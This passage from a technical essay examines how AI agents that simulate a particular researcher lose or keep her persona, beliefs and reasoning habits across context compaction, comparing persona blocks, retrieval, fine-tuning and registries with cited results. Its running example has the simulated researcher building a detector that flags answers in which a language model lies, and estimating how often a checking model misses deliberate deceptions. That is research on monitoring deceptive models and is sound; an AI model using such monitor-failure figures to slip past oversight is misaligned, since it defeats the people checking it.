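Restoring the block for the user's next message prevented the failure in all 10 sessions. In all 5 conversations where the agent had been treating Paul as somebody else, it began speaking as him within one turn after the block was restored.

Arguing with the agent was much less reliable. In the original incident, the user objected that he was reading the agent's messages on Discord, and the agent seemed to return to normal. The same objection restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of the 37 sessions that had failed. Fraile Navarro also asked 18 agents that appeared to have recovered a neutral question, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul. The rest answered as Claude, and some added that Paul was the name of the bot. All 17 agents that had kept the block answered as Paul. These counts use categories that he revised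 after the coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result, with 0 of the 18 and 15 of the 17 answering as Paul.

Even the visible failures depended on the greeting mentioning Paul by name. When it didn't, none of ten agents without the block treated him as somebody else, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked directly.

Fraile Navarro concludes that a model can represent a persona without enacting it. The model represents Paul when its context contains information it can use to answer questions about him, and enacts Paul when it speaks and acts as him, using "I" to mean Paul. The agents without the block still had the conversation in which they had been Paul, but most treated it as a record of someone else's life.

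A simulated person can fail in the same way. When asked, an agent might correctly say that the researcher gives single-benchmark results a 60 per cent chance of failing on a second benchmark, and then build its next experiment on such a result. An operator who checks the summary for her beliefs, or asks the agent to list them, learns only whether they are represented. To test whether they are enacted, the operator has to give the agent a decision that depends on them.

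Neither study checked a simulation against a real person's answers. Ding and colleagues measured the manner of the default assistant, which the model learned in training, so compaction can't delete it from the weights. The researcher's 10 per cent limit on lost performance may exist only in the run history, and a compaction could remove it without affecting the manner of answering. Paul was an invented persona, and Fraile Navarro scored mainly whether the agent spoke as Paul, not what Paul believed. An agent could give the researcher's name when asked who it is and still hold the typical views of her field rather than her own. Fraile Navarro's experiments also covered only one model and one kind of scaffold, and compressed the scheduled turns into a short time.

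### An order for the diagnosis

The causes of a changed character leave different traces in the request sent to the model and in copies of the agent from before and after the compaction.

| Cause | Persona block in the request | Copy just before compaction | Copy just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block missing since an earlier turn | Absent before and after | Changed, unless recent conversation keeps it in character | Changed |
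| Block lost at the compaction | Absent only after | In character | Changed |
| Character or manner changed earlier | Present | Changed | Changed |
| Summary dropped the detail | Present | In character | Changed |

Copies alone can't show whether a block was lost at the compaction or the summary dropped a detail, so the operator should first check what the model was sent. The operator should save the full request for the first call after any compaction or pause and compare its system prompt with Monday's. A drop of 17,000 characters, as in Paul's case, is obvious. In Claude Code, the /context command lists the instruction and memory files that loaded. Asking the agent gives weaker evidence, because it may be able to describe the persona from its history even when the block is gone. The operator should also read the model's raw replies. Paul's delivery software would have discarded 9 of the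 37 failed replies before the user saw them, and would have removed the telltale heartbeat code from 19 others.

If the block is there, the operator should next compare a copy from the last call before the compaction with one from the first call after it, before any new work enters the context. Both should get the same probes several times, and for a real person the probes should come from her inventory. If only the later copy has changed, the compaction is the likely cause. If both have changed, the operator can work backwards through earlier copies, as far as the first hour if necessary, to find when the change began. As with the retained share, the control should be a copy with a compacted history and no person in it.

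The operator should restore the block only after that, and on a copy first. If the block was missing and the character returns with it, the fault is in the scaffold, and a new compaction prompt won't fix it. If the block was present all along, repeating it late in the context acts as a reminder, so another copy should get an unrelated exchange of the same length. Any improvement that both copies show comes from the interruption, not from what the block says about the researcher. If the summary dropped a detail such as her 10 per cent limit, only a text that contains the limit should make her refuse a method that performs 15 per cent worse again. The operator should test that decision rather than check whether the agent chats normally, since 17 of the 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally still didn't speak as Paul.

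## Keeping the record of the person outside the summary

The laboratory has the researcher's interviews, her papers and the twelve-item inventory before the run begins, so none of this material has to be compacted. The builder can send these records to the model on every turn, fetch parts of them when they seem relevant, turn them into rules for making decisions, or train the model on them.

### A persona block on every turn

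Every call includes the persona block, and compaction leaves it unchanged. The main drawback is its size. In a 200,000-token window, a 30,000-token record takes up 15 per cent and a 3,000-token version 1.5 per cent. The inventory alone, at perhaps 500 tokens, would take up 0.25 per cent.

A large block also makes the agent compact more often, because it leaves less room for work in between. For the agent that compacts at 150,000 tokens and keeps 10,000 each time, a 30,000-token block raises the number of compactions over 850,000 tokens of work from six to seven. The agent that compacts at 20,000 tokens and keeps 5,000 can't fit the long block, and even the 3,000-token version raises its compactions from 56 to 70 over the same amount of work. The model also has to process the block on each call, so the long version adds 30 million tokens over a thousand calls.

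The longer block may not be worth its extra length. Peng and colleagues replaced their full personas with a list of statements about a tenth as long. The list gave, for example, a person's percentile rank on each Big Five trait instead of the 44 questions and answers behind the ranks. The twins performed about equally well with either version. But neither version predicted individuals well, so the short one may have kept everything useful, or both may have lacked what mattered. A builder would do better to write the short block from the inventory than to have a model condense the interviews.

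A model can also rely too heavily on a statement in the block. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, simulated 710 people who had talked to strangers on video calls, and asked each simulation how much it liked its partner on a scale from 1 to 7. The real people averaged 6.0 and the simulations about 4.5. Adding one sentence with the person's average past rating raised the simulations' average to 5.7. With that sentence, the simulations' ratings correlated with the real people's at 0.284, but when the sentence gave someone else's average, the correlation fell to 0.005. The simulations were mostly repeating the number they had been given and took little account of the conversation.

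The simulation could misapply the researcher's 60 per cent in item 1 in the same way. If the block records only that she gives single-benchmark results a 60 per cent chance of failing, the simulation may give that figure for every benchmark, including one she has checked herself and trusts. The block should therefore also record which cases the figure covers and what would change it.

### Retrieving passages from the source record

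A record on file can be any length, because only the passages that the agent fetches take up context. Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025), in *ID-RAG*, give a procedure for fetching them. They store the person as a graph, in which the nodes are beliefs, traits, values, preferences and goals, and the links between them are relations such as "values" or "believes". At each step of a run:

1. The agent receives an observation, such as a new experimental result.
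2. It retrieves relevant memories of the run so far.
3. It combines the two into a working memory.
4. A model reads the working memory and writes a query for the graph. In the version they tested, the query lists the types of relation to look for, in order of priority, with keywords as a fallback.
5. A search returns the best matches, and can also return their neighbours in the graph.
6. The scaffold turns these into plain sentences and adds them to the working memory.
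7. The model chooses an action.
8. The system can then update the graph with new beliefs, although the tested version did not.

The action is A = Π(WM ⊕ K), where Π is the model, WM is the working memory, K is the retrieved facts about the person, and ⊕ means that the scaffold joins the two texts.

Platnick and colleagues tested this in a simulated mayoral election with two invented candidates, whose graphs had only 17 and 16 nodes. In the baseline, a model rewrote each candidate's self-description at every step from the 25 memories with the highest salience scores, which is roughly what happens to a simulated person who exists only in the run history. A third version put the whole graph in the context every time. After each of seven steps, the candidates took a 20-question quiz about themselves, and their answers were scored by how close they were in meaning to the right ones.

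By the last step, retrieval had raised the scores of the GPT-4o mini candidates from 0.51 to 0.58 and from 0.52 to 0.60. The gains are modest, especially since the candidates with retrieval could consult the graph during the quiz. There was little reason to search such a small graph, since supplying all of it clearly beat the baseline with every model and improved one candidate's actions more than retrieval did.

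The simulations also finished sooner, because the agents spent less time in repetitive conversations. With GPT-4o, retrieval cut the time by 19 per cent and the full graph by 41 per cent. With GPT-4o mini, retrieval cut it by 58 per cent and the full graph by only about 22 per cent. Platnick and colleagues suggest that the full identity was too much information for the smaller model. Seventeen facts seem too few for that, and each figure is an average of only four runs.

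Li, Venkit and colleagues (2026) provide the better evidence for a large record in *InterviewSim*. They collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, an average of 11.5 hours each, and compared methods on the 100 people with the most material. GPT-4.1 answered 30,355 questions drawn from these people's most recent interviews, using only their earlier interviews. The table gives scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of three judge models, except for the multiple-choice questions, which need no judge.

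| What GPT-4.1 received | Similarity to the real answer (1 to 5) | Answers that contradicted known facts | Personality match | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.21 | 19.9% | 71.8% | 85.9% |
| Profile from Wikipedia | 2.17 | 20.1% | 74.0% | 86.0% |
| 100 past answers, retrieved by similarity to the question | 2.61 | 14.9% | 75.6% | 87.7% |
| 100 past answers in order of date | 2.50 | 16.2% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
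| 1,000 past answers in order of date | 2.62 | 12.4% | 70.2% | 89.3% |

Retrieval gave the better personality match, and the long context produced fewer contradictions and more correct facts. All three judges agreed on the personality match and the contradictions. Most of the benefit of the long context came by 500 answers, since going from 500 to 1,000 didn't reduce contradictions significantly.

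However, 1,000 questions and answers of average length take up about 130,000 tokens, or nearly two thirds of a 200,000-token window. A hundred retrieved answers take up about 13,000. Keeping all 1,000 in context leaves little room for an agent that also has to run experiments for four days.

Small differences in the similarity scores deserve little weight. When a judge's scores for two answers differed by one point, human annotators agreed with the judge about which was closer to the truth only 46 per cent of the time. The people simulated are also so famous that GPT-4.1 answered 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions when given only their names. A simulation of an obscure researcher would benefit more from having her record and would suffer more when retrieval fails.

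Retrieval can also supplement a persona block. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, predicted the later answers of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 per cent of the answers with no information about the person, 50.7 per cent with background facts, and 52.1 per cent with background facts and a written profile of earlier answers. Adding the most relevant of the original answers raised this to 53.1 per cent, about a fifth of the total gain. The simulations still did worst on unusual answers, where individual detail matters most.

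### Why retrieval misses reasoning habits

A similarity search compares each passage with a query based on what the agent is doing. This works well for finding the researcher's limit on lost performance (item 7). An agent choosing between an explainable method and a more accurate one will probably search for something about explanation and performance, and the passage uses the same words.

Her habit of writing down in advance which outcome would make her drop an idea (item 10) is much harder to find by search. The agent needs this habit whenever it is about to open a results file, but its query then will be about the file, such as the accuracy of the latest training run. The search returns what she has said about accuracy and training runs. The habit applies to every experiment she runs, but nothing in the query resembles it.

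Tests of assistants that remember their users show the same weakness. In *Madeleine* (2026), two standard search models left the relevant memory out of the top ten results in 10.9 and 12.9 per cent of cases when it was linked to the query by cause and effect, but in 33 to 43 per cent when the link was a goal or a value. A search model trained on simulated lives reduced the failures for goals and values to between 20 and 24 per cent. If a reasoning habit were as hard to find as a goal, and the researcher ran 30 experiments, the standard models would miss it in 10 to 13 of them.

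*TriggerBench* (2026) comes closer to the researcher's case. In its tests, a user states a constraint early, the conversation moves on, and a later request makes the constraint relevant without mentioning it. In three of the benchmark's categories, the constraint was no closer in meaning to that request than to the unrelated conversation in between. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) reports 51.62 per cent accuracy for the benchmark's retrieval baseline.

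*Keep It InMind* (2026) explains why organizing the memory better may not help. The model could infer that a habit applies, but it receives only the passages that the search has already chosen, and the search can't determine whether a habit applies. Graphs and planned series of queries still rely on similarity at some step to retrieve passages.

Loosening the search brings in irrelevant passages. *PersistBench* (2026) tested several similarity thresholds and found that higher ones kept memories out of unrelated subjects but also excluded memories that would have helped. Another remedy is to give each habit a strength and multiply it by the similarity score, so that a strong habit can be retrieved on a weak cue. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) does this in one of the methods it compares. ID-RAG's queries by type of relation could also fetch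 everything filed under "habits" at each step, but then those habits might as well be in the persona block.

### Rules for how the person decides

The model may have the right facts about a person and still not know how she would use them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Elder-Sim*, a platform for simulating elderly patients and the people around them, added an explicit structure for this, taken from cognitive behavioural therapy. It has three layers:

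- **Background:** the events that shaped the person, such as a loss or a diagnosis.
- **Beliefs:** core beliefs ("I am helpless"), conditional rules that follow from them ("If I ask for help, people will reject me"), and habitual ways of coping.
- **Response:** a situation sets off an automatic thought, which leads to an emotion with a strength from 0 to 1, and then to an action.

They gave six invented characters ten situations, five times each, and scored the replies for the Big Five traits. They added the components one at a time. Internal consistency (Cronbach's α) measures how well scores that should reflect the same trait agree, with a maximum of 1.

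| Version | Internal consistency | Stability on repetition | Characters correctly told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality described in the prompt | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3% |
| With persistent memory | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9% |
| With the three-layer structure as well | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4% |
| With fine-tuning as well | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2% |

The explicit structure made a large difference to internal consistency, while persistent memory alone made almost none, and that change was not statistically significant. This suggests that the builder should spell out what triggers a habit of the researcher's and what she does next. Item 11 might become: "When a result is better than expected, assume first that the measurement is wrong. Look for a fault before an explanation."

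However, the prompt in every version already described the character, and no compaction removed anything, so memory had little to restore. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, since a caricature who distrusted everything would be very consistent. None of the six characters was a real person, so their accuracy couldn't be checked against one.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, did check rules against real people. Their system predicted whether participants in the Twin-2K-500 panel would buy a product at a given price. It proposed six traits that might matter, then tested each by comparing predictions with and without the evidence for it:

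benefit of a trait = average accuracy with the evidence − average accuracy without it

The two traits that survived were restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, supported by only seven survey answers per person. The system then wrote rules for when each trait counts, in which direction, and when to ignore it. For 30 new people and 20 new products, GPT-5.4 nano correctly predicted 62.3 per cent of purchase decisions when given the rules and seven answers, compared with 57.3 per cent when given each person's full survey record. Against answers the same people gave in a later survey, its accuracy was 62.6 and 55.8 per cent, respectively.

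This covers one narrow task, and the system learned its rules from the answers of 20 other people. No such data exist for the researcher's decisions about experiments. But a builder can test the researcher's inventory the same way, by asking her to decide some new cases and checking whether each rule brings the simulation's choices closer to hers.

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), a later study by the same three researchers, offers less evidence that recording habits helps. It divided the records of 100 people into background, decision procedure (how the person reasons) and evaluation (what the person values). Adding evaluation to the other two raised accuracy by 1.44 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 1.22 with GPT-5.4 mini. Most of that improvement came from the same kind of purchase questions. Adding the decision procedure gave no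 significant overall gain with either model, whatever else the profile contained.

The result supports including priorities in the block. It is weaker evidence against including habits, because the decision procedures were descriptions that a model inferred from personality scales and cognitive tests, not rules with a trigger and an action. Survey questions also give few chances to use a habit such as designing an experiment to distinguish between two explanations.

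### Training the person into the weights

If the person is in the weights, she takes up no context and no compaction can remove her. Most attempts use LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + c × BA

B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W, and c is a fixed scale. The result, called an adapter, is small enough to make one for each person.

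Much of this work aims to reproduce a person's style. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trains an adapter for each user to rewrite AI-edited text in that user's manner. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini on a person's conversations, annotated with the timing and rhythm of their speech. *Beyond Profile* (2025) aims to capture a person's ideological perspective as well as their writing style and tone.

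Li and colleagues measured what such training preserves. For each of their 100 public figures, they trained a separate adapter for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 1,375 questions and answers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Similarity to the real answer (1 to 5) | Contradictions | Personality match | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.67 | 14.7% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| 100 past answers in the context | 2.73 | 13.8% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
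| One adapter per person | 2.44 | 16.6% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| One adapter for all 1,000 people | 2.33 | 18.2% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what the person knows. The multiple-choice results don't quite fit this, because the individual adapters had the highest accuracy. The adapters apparently helped the model recognize the right answer but made it more likely to contradict the facts when it wrote its own. Those contradictions matter more for a simulated researcher, who has to write plans and draw conclusions. A larger model might do better.

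A simulation can sound like a person without judging others as she would. In the video-call study, Ye, Chen and colleagues had the simulated strangers talk to each other and used the conversations to predict how much the real pairs had liked each other. They trained one adapter on everybody's speech and also tried steering, which adds a pattern computed for each person to the model's internal activity. In the planned test, using both didn't improve the predictions. In an exploratory round, the correlation between predicted and real liking fell from 0.277 without either to 0.129 with the adapter and 0.004 with steering. Simulations with the adapter repeated whole sentences in about 70 per cent of conversations, compared with 6 per cent without it.

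A small statistical model did help. It was trained on other real calls and combined the simulation's impressions of the conversation with the person's questionnaire and past ratings. The correlation between its predictions and real liking was 0.059 higher than for a simpler regression on questionnaires and past ratings, though the confidence interval (0.001 to 0.115) barely excludes zero. The same kind of model still gained 0.022 without the simulation's impressions, so they account for only part of the improvement. A laboratory would need many recorded decisions by the researcher to train anything similar.

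Weights are also hard to inspect and correct. If the researcher changes her mind about item 4, the builder can update a persona block by editing one line, but updating an adapter means retraining it and checking what else changed. Moving to a new base model also requires retraining. Fine-tuning is the method best protected against compaction, but none of these experiments tested whether it preserves reasoning habits, which are the details retrieval is most likely to miss.

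### Where to put each item

The following division is a judgement, since none of these studies compared the four methods on the same person over several compactions. The whole inventory is short enough to fit in the persona block, so the main choices are how to phrase each item there and what to leave on file.

| | In the persona block | On file, for retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs (items 1–5) | The probability, the cases it covers and what would change it | Her arguments and the evidence she cites |
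| Priorities (items 6–9) | Both sides of the trade-off, and the limit | Past decisions in which she made that trade |
| Reasoning habits (items 10–12) | A rule with a trigger, an action and any exception | Examples of her reasoning through a problem |
| Life, career and publications | A few lines | Everything else |

With an example for each habit, the block might take up 1,500 tokens, or 0.75 per cent of the window. Fine-tuning is worth trying only if her voice matters, and the builder should then check that the adapter hasn't made her worse at research.

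The habits may need more than a line in the block, because a model can ignore an instruction in its context. For item 10, the scaffold could refuse to open a results file until the agent has written down which outcome would make it drop the idea. The agent would then take this step in every experiment, whatever the summary omits. But the builder could no longer tell whether the simulation would have taken the step unprompted, and the agent may still ignore what it wrote after seeing the result.

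## Recording what the simulated person comes to think during the run

The persona block and the files behind it hold only what the laboratory knew about the researcher before Monday. By Thursday the simulated researcher has formed views that nobody could have written down in advance. It doubts a conjecture it started with, finds one line of work ugly, and has dropped an approach for a particular reason. These views exist only in the run history unless the builder saves them elsewhere.

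Losing the views a simulated researcher forms during the run harms her work as well as her likeness to the real person, because a researcher who has forgotten why she dropped an approach will probably try it again. But the real researcher never stated these views, unlike those in the inventory, so they are evidence about her only to the extent that the simulation was still faithful when it formed them.

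### A page of notes and its summary

Suppose the four-day project is to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers in which the model is lying. The simulated researcher tests it on two sets of answers, A and B, both containing planted lies. At turn 412, on the afternoon of Tuesday 29 September 2026, she writes:

The detector catches 91% of the lies in set A but only 64% in set B. I had attributed this to the longer answers in B, but cutting them to the length of those in A raised the score by only two points, so I now give that explanation about a one in four chance. I suspect the detector has learned the style in which we wrote the lies for A. Using a separate cut-off score for each set raises B to 83%, but we would be choosing the cut-off with the answers in front of us, and every new set would need its own. I'm dropping this approach, even though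 it would make the better table. The detector also flagged eleven honest answers with dates in them, which may mean nothing. Next, I'll rewrite all the lies in one neutral style and run both sets again.

A task-oriented compactor might reduce the page to this:

The detector scores 91% on set A and 64% on set B. Answer length has been ruled out as the cause of the gap. Separate cut-offs raise the score on set B to 83%, but they have not been adopted. The next step is to rewrite the lies in a neutral style and rerun both sets.

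An agent could carry out the next step from this summary, but the summary changes one chance in four to "ruled out" and omits the researcher's reason for rejecting separate cut-offs. If the rewritten lies make no difference on Wednesday, the agent will find an untried method in the summary that adds 19 points. The researcher would refuse to use it, but the simulation no longer has her reason for refusing.

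### A registry outside the summary

The extractor that Wang and colleagues built for CONPACT keeps users' standing instructions out of the compactor's hands. It uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small openly available model, with no extra training, and works alongside whatever compactor the agent already has:

1. After each user message, the scaffold sends the small model that message, the assistant message just before it, and the registry so far.
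2. The model looks for instructions that should outlast the current task. It asks whether each one would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later, and discards any case that isn't clear. It also ignores one-off corrections and background facts.
3. For each instruction it finds, it writes a one-sentence version and copies a short piece of the user's message as evidence. Most messages yield nothing.
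4. The scaffold appends the new entries to the registry. The model sees the old entries only so that it can avoid duplicates, and the assistant message only so that it can resolve phrases such as "do that going forward".
5. When the context fills up, the compactor summarizes the history as usual, and the scaffold places the registry after the summary.

The new context is C(H) ⊕ S, where C(H) is the summary of the history H and S is the registry. The compactor never rewrites S, so an entry stays the same through any number of compactions.

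| | Tool-use runs | Research runs | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints kept in the summary | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Constraints kept in the registry | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Compliance with the summary alone | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Compliance with the registry added | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |
| Compliance with the original constraint added | 98.4% | 96.0% | 94.4% |

These figures are averages over the compactors. The registry did nearly as well as repeating the original constraint and closed most of the gap between types of instruction. It kept 91.3 per cent of the instructions about process, which summaries had lost most often.

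### Why the extractor would miss the researcher's views

The extractor looks for instructions only in the user's messages, and its prompt forbids recording anything from the assistant's. This makes sense for constraints, which users issue, but the researcher's views appear in the agent's own turns. CONPACT's research runs, the closest match to her four days of work, average about 310 turns, of which one is a user message. In such a run the extractor would read only the opening request, not turn 412.

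Reading the other turns would take little time. The extractor took about 13 seconds to process the 257 user messages in an average chat, so 310 turns would take about 16 seconds at the same speed, or somewhat longer if they contain large tool outputs.

Deciding what to record is harder. People usually state their instructions, but a simulated researcher may show that she distrusts a result only by running the comparison again, which leaves no sentence to copy as evidence. Her turns also contain many statements that aren't her own views, such as hypotheses she wants to test, objections she goes on to answer, and passages from other people's papers. The extractor's test of persistence is also too strict for her. Her objection to separate cut-offs would fail it because the objection has no bearing on an unrelated question, yet it should last as long as the project.

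### Checking the summary instead

Another approach keeps everything in one summary and tries to make it more accurate. Min and Chen's version, source-judged compaction, splits the compactor's finished summary into entries and finds the passages in the tool outputs relevant to each one. A judge model then estimates the probability that the entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The method deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

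Min and Chen found that compactors add reasoning of their own, which the agent then treats as fact. In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The compactor recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line instead of marking it "no". In 29 of the 35 failed runs they traced, the agent failed by acting on a specific summary entry, and the environment's outputs supported only four of those entries. With source-judged compaction, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across two benchmarks and two models.

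For a simulated person, the method would delete much of what the builder wants to keep, because views the agent formed for itself have no source in a tool's output. It would keep the entry "separate cut-offs raise B to 83%" but delete "dropped because we would choose them with the answers in front of us". If the compactor put both in a single entry, that entry would probably survive, because the judge checks only whether an entry contains some information with a source. Entries with a source were correct only slightly more often than entries without one (92.2 per cent against 90.6 per cent).

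Min and Chen note that in a longer conversation the user's messages would have to count as sources too. A builder could also count the simulated person's own turns, so that the judge checks whether she expressed the view the summary attributes to her. The judge would have to compare how strongly she held the view as well as its topic, or it would accept "ruled out" as a fair version of "one chance in four". Min and Chen tested neither change, but one of their findings suggests that the check would be useful. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and open tasks in one summary reappeared in the next, yet each new summary contained about four. A view attributed to the simulated person may therefore be one that the compactor made up in the latest summary.

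Slipstream, the system by Chen and colleagues, lets the agent keep working on its full context while a compactor writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in the meantime and supports the same plan. If the summary scores below 7 out of 10, the system repairs it before the agent switches to it. Accuracy was 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary compaction. A version that ran the agent and compactor at the same time but skipped the check saved time without gaining much accuracy, so the improvement came from the check.

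This suits a simulated person in one respect, because the extra steps come from a simulation that has not yet lost anything. If the researcher looks for a measurement fault during those steps and the summary would lead her to skip it, the judge may notice. The overlap lasted only 2.1 steps on average in web searches and 3.7 in coding, which was long enough for those tasks because 88 to 100 per cent of errors first showed within three steps. After turn 412, however, the researcher spends her next steps rewriting lies and has no reason to think about separate cut-offs. The judge would therefore pass the summary, and the missing reason would not matter until Wednesday. During the overlap, the scaffold could also ask a copy of the agent about decisions that aren't due yet.

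### Keeping the original words

A scaffold can also delete old context instead of paraphrasing it. In *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), the agent divides its work into exploratory episodes, which gather information, and action episodes, which change something. For each action, the agent names the explorations it relied on. When the context passes a limit (80,000 tokens in their tests), the scaffold follows a fixed rule and deletes the oldest finished action episodes first, since their effects are already in the files. It deletes an exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it, and it never deletes user messages.

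With structured eviction, GPT-5.4 worked through the 89 tasks of a command-line benchmark in one session of 80 million tokens. It averaged 68.25 per cent over five runs, compared with 68.40 per cent when every task had a fresh session. But the tasks were independent, so the agent could succeed without remembering earlier ones. Better evidence for memory comes from a single case in which the agent had to extend its own addition to the Linux kernel. It still had the details of the first step in context with structured eviction, but had to look them up again with ordinary compaction.

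The method deletes text without rewriting what remains, so "one chance in four" can't turn into "ruled out". But the order of deletion puts a simulated person's views at risk. Within an exploratory episode, the agent's reasoning is deleted first, on the assumption that its conclusions show in the tool calls and decisions that follow. Her rejection of separate cut-offs led to no tool call, so deleting the reasoning could remove the only record of it. A deleted exploration still leaves the short description that the agent wrote when it closed the episode, and the builder could tell the agent to include any view it formed in that description. A third type of episode, reserved for views and exempt from deletion, would be safer.

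The scaffold can also keep every message in storage and give the agent a tool to search them. *You don't need long context* describes an agent that tosses coins and records the results. Summaries of a fixed size must eventually omit some tosses, but the agent can still look them up in the stored messages. On seven benchmarks with long inputs, the paper compares reading selected parts with receiving the whole text. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher with selected parts, and GPT-5.6 Sol always scored higher, by 1.0 to 30.9 points. Some of the inputs ran to a million tokens, more than the researcher's four days would produce.

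In all these benchmarks, though, the agent knew what to look for because it was given a question. As with searches of the source record, the simulation may have no reason to look, because on Thursday separate cut-offs can seem like a new idea. Wang, You and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, where models often fail to recall and apply what they know about their character unless something in the conversation explicitly prompts them. A short registry entry could supply the prompt. For example, "Rejected separate cut-offs, see turn 412" takes about a dozen tokens and shows the agent that there is something to look up.

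### Memory built for playing a character

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Facts to Insights* that ordinary memory systems lead to generic replies because they record what happened but not what it meant to the character. Their system, DualMem, keeps one stream of memory for facts and another for the character's interpretation of them. For turn 412, the first stream would contain the scores of 91, 64 and 83 per cent, and the second would contain the researcher's opinion that the 83 is worth nothing because of how she would have to obtain it.

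They also built a dataset, RoleMemo, with four kinds of task that require the model to interpret facts as the character would. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for DualMem outperformed systems that used the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 but lacked the second stream. Those systems weren't trained for the task, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the second stream and how much from the training. An interpretation stream also adds another place where the model can exaggerate the character.

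Other role-play systems start with a character who already has memories. *Staying In Character* (2026) draws on eight novels and lets each character retrieve only facts that the character could know. *MemRole* (2026) also uses novels, and trains models to reason from a character's memories to a decision. It leaves acquiring and revising memories during a conversation to future work, but the simulated researcher needs to do both.

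### Two entries for turn 412

A registry for a simulated person can combine the extractor's separate list with DualMem's attention to interpretation. Turn 412 would produce at least these two entries:

| | Entry 7 | Entry 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The longer answers in set B explain most of its lower score | A separate cut-off for each test set is not an acceptable way to raise the score |
| Confidence | 25 per cent | No number; she gave up a better table for it |
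| Reason | Cutting the answers to equal length raised the score by only two points | She would choose the cut-off knowing the answers, and every new set would need its own |
| Her words | "about one chance in four" | "It's ugly" |
| Source turn | 412 | 412 |
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 |

Her guess about the style of the lies would be a third entry, but the remark about dates wouldn't go in the record because she hadn't decided that it meant anything.

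CONPACT's rule of discarding uncertain cases should apply here only when it's unclear whether the researcher holds a view. If she clearly holds it but isn't sure it's true, the extracting model should keep the view and record her uncertainty in the confidence row. When a view shows only in her behaviour, such as a comparison she ran twice, the entry can cite the two turns instead of a quotation and be labelled as inferred.

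Either the agent or a second model could write the entries. A second model would have to infer more of what the agent meant, but giving the agent extra bookkeeping may change how it works. Semenov and Dorofeev saw agents rush some explorations and repeat others. They suspected that labelling episodes had confused the agents, but couldn't confirm it. For a simulation whose purpose is to behave like one person, a second model is probably the better choice.

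### Changing an entry without losing the old one

On Wednesday, at turn 655, the simulated researcher discovers that many of the lies in set B came at the end of the answer, so that when she shortened the answers she had cut the lies off. Her test of answer length was faulty, and she raises her confidence in that explanation from 25 to 50 per cent. The registry should handle the change by four rules:

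1. **Leave the source record alone.** It contains what the real person said and did, and nothing that happens in a run can alter that.
2. **Add a new entry instead of editing the old one.** Entry 12 gives the figure of 50 per cent and names entry 7 as the one it replaces.
3. **Log the reason and the turn.** Entry 12 cites the faulty test and turn 655. If no turn shows the simulation changing its mind, the change came from the compactor or the extractor, and the scaffold should reject it.
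4. **Keep the old entry.** The scaffold can drop entry 7 from the context to save space, but it stays in storage.

Appending to the log also avoids the damage that models did to their notes by continually rewriting them. The log also lets an operator tell learning from drift. If the simulated person's confidence doubled because of a faulty test, they would be responding as a good researcher should, but if it doubled over three summaries with no test in between, something would be wrong.

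The first rule doesn't settle what to do when the simulation comes to disagree with the inventory. Suppose the simulation spends two days working with a second model that checks the detector's work, and then lowers item 5 (the chance that such a model misses at least half of the deliberate deceptions) from 30 per cent to 10. The real researcher would presumably learn from the same results, so it's reasonable to use the new figure for the rest of this project. For other work, the old figure should stand until somebody has asked her. She can also read the registry and strike out any view she would never have formed.

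### When a passing remark becomes a conviction

A careless remark in a summary has a fair chance of disappearing at the next compaction, but a mistake in a registry comes back every time. In the CONPACT tests, the model complied with the constraints in more than nine cases out of ten when the registry was placed after the summary, so it would probably follow a mistaken entry about as faithfully. If the extracting model had turned "It's ugly" into "dislikes methods that need a cut-off", the simulated researcher might spend Thursday rejecting almost every detector.

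CONPACT's retention figures count the constraints that reached the registry, so wrong entries don't lower them. Wrong entries matter more once the extractor reads the agent's turns, because few of those turns express lasting views. Suppose a run has 3,000 turns, 15 of which express a view worth keeping. An extractor that finds 14 of the 15 but wrongly records something from 1 per cent of the other turns would add about 30 wrong entries, or about two for every correct one.

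A false entry can also reinforce itself if the simulation repeats it and the extractor counts the repetition as new evidence. Only turns from before the entry appeared, or from a copy of the agent without it, should count as evidence for it. Source-judged compaction has a similar problem because it treats the previous summary as a source, so an entry that has passed once already has support at the next compaction.

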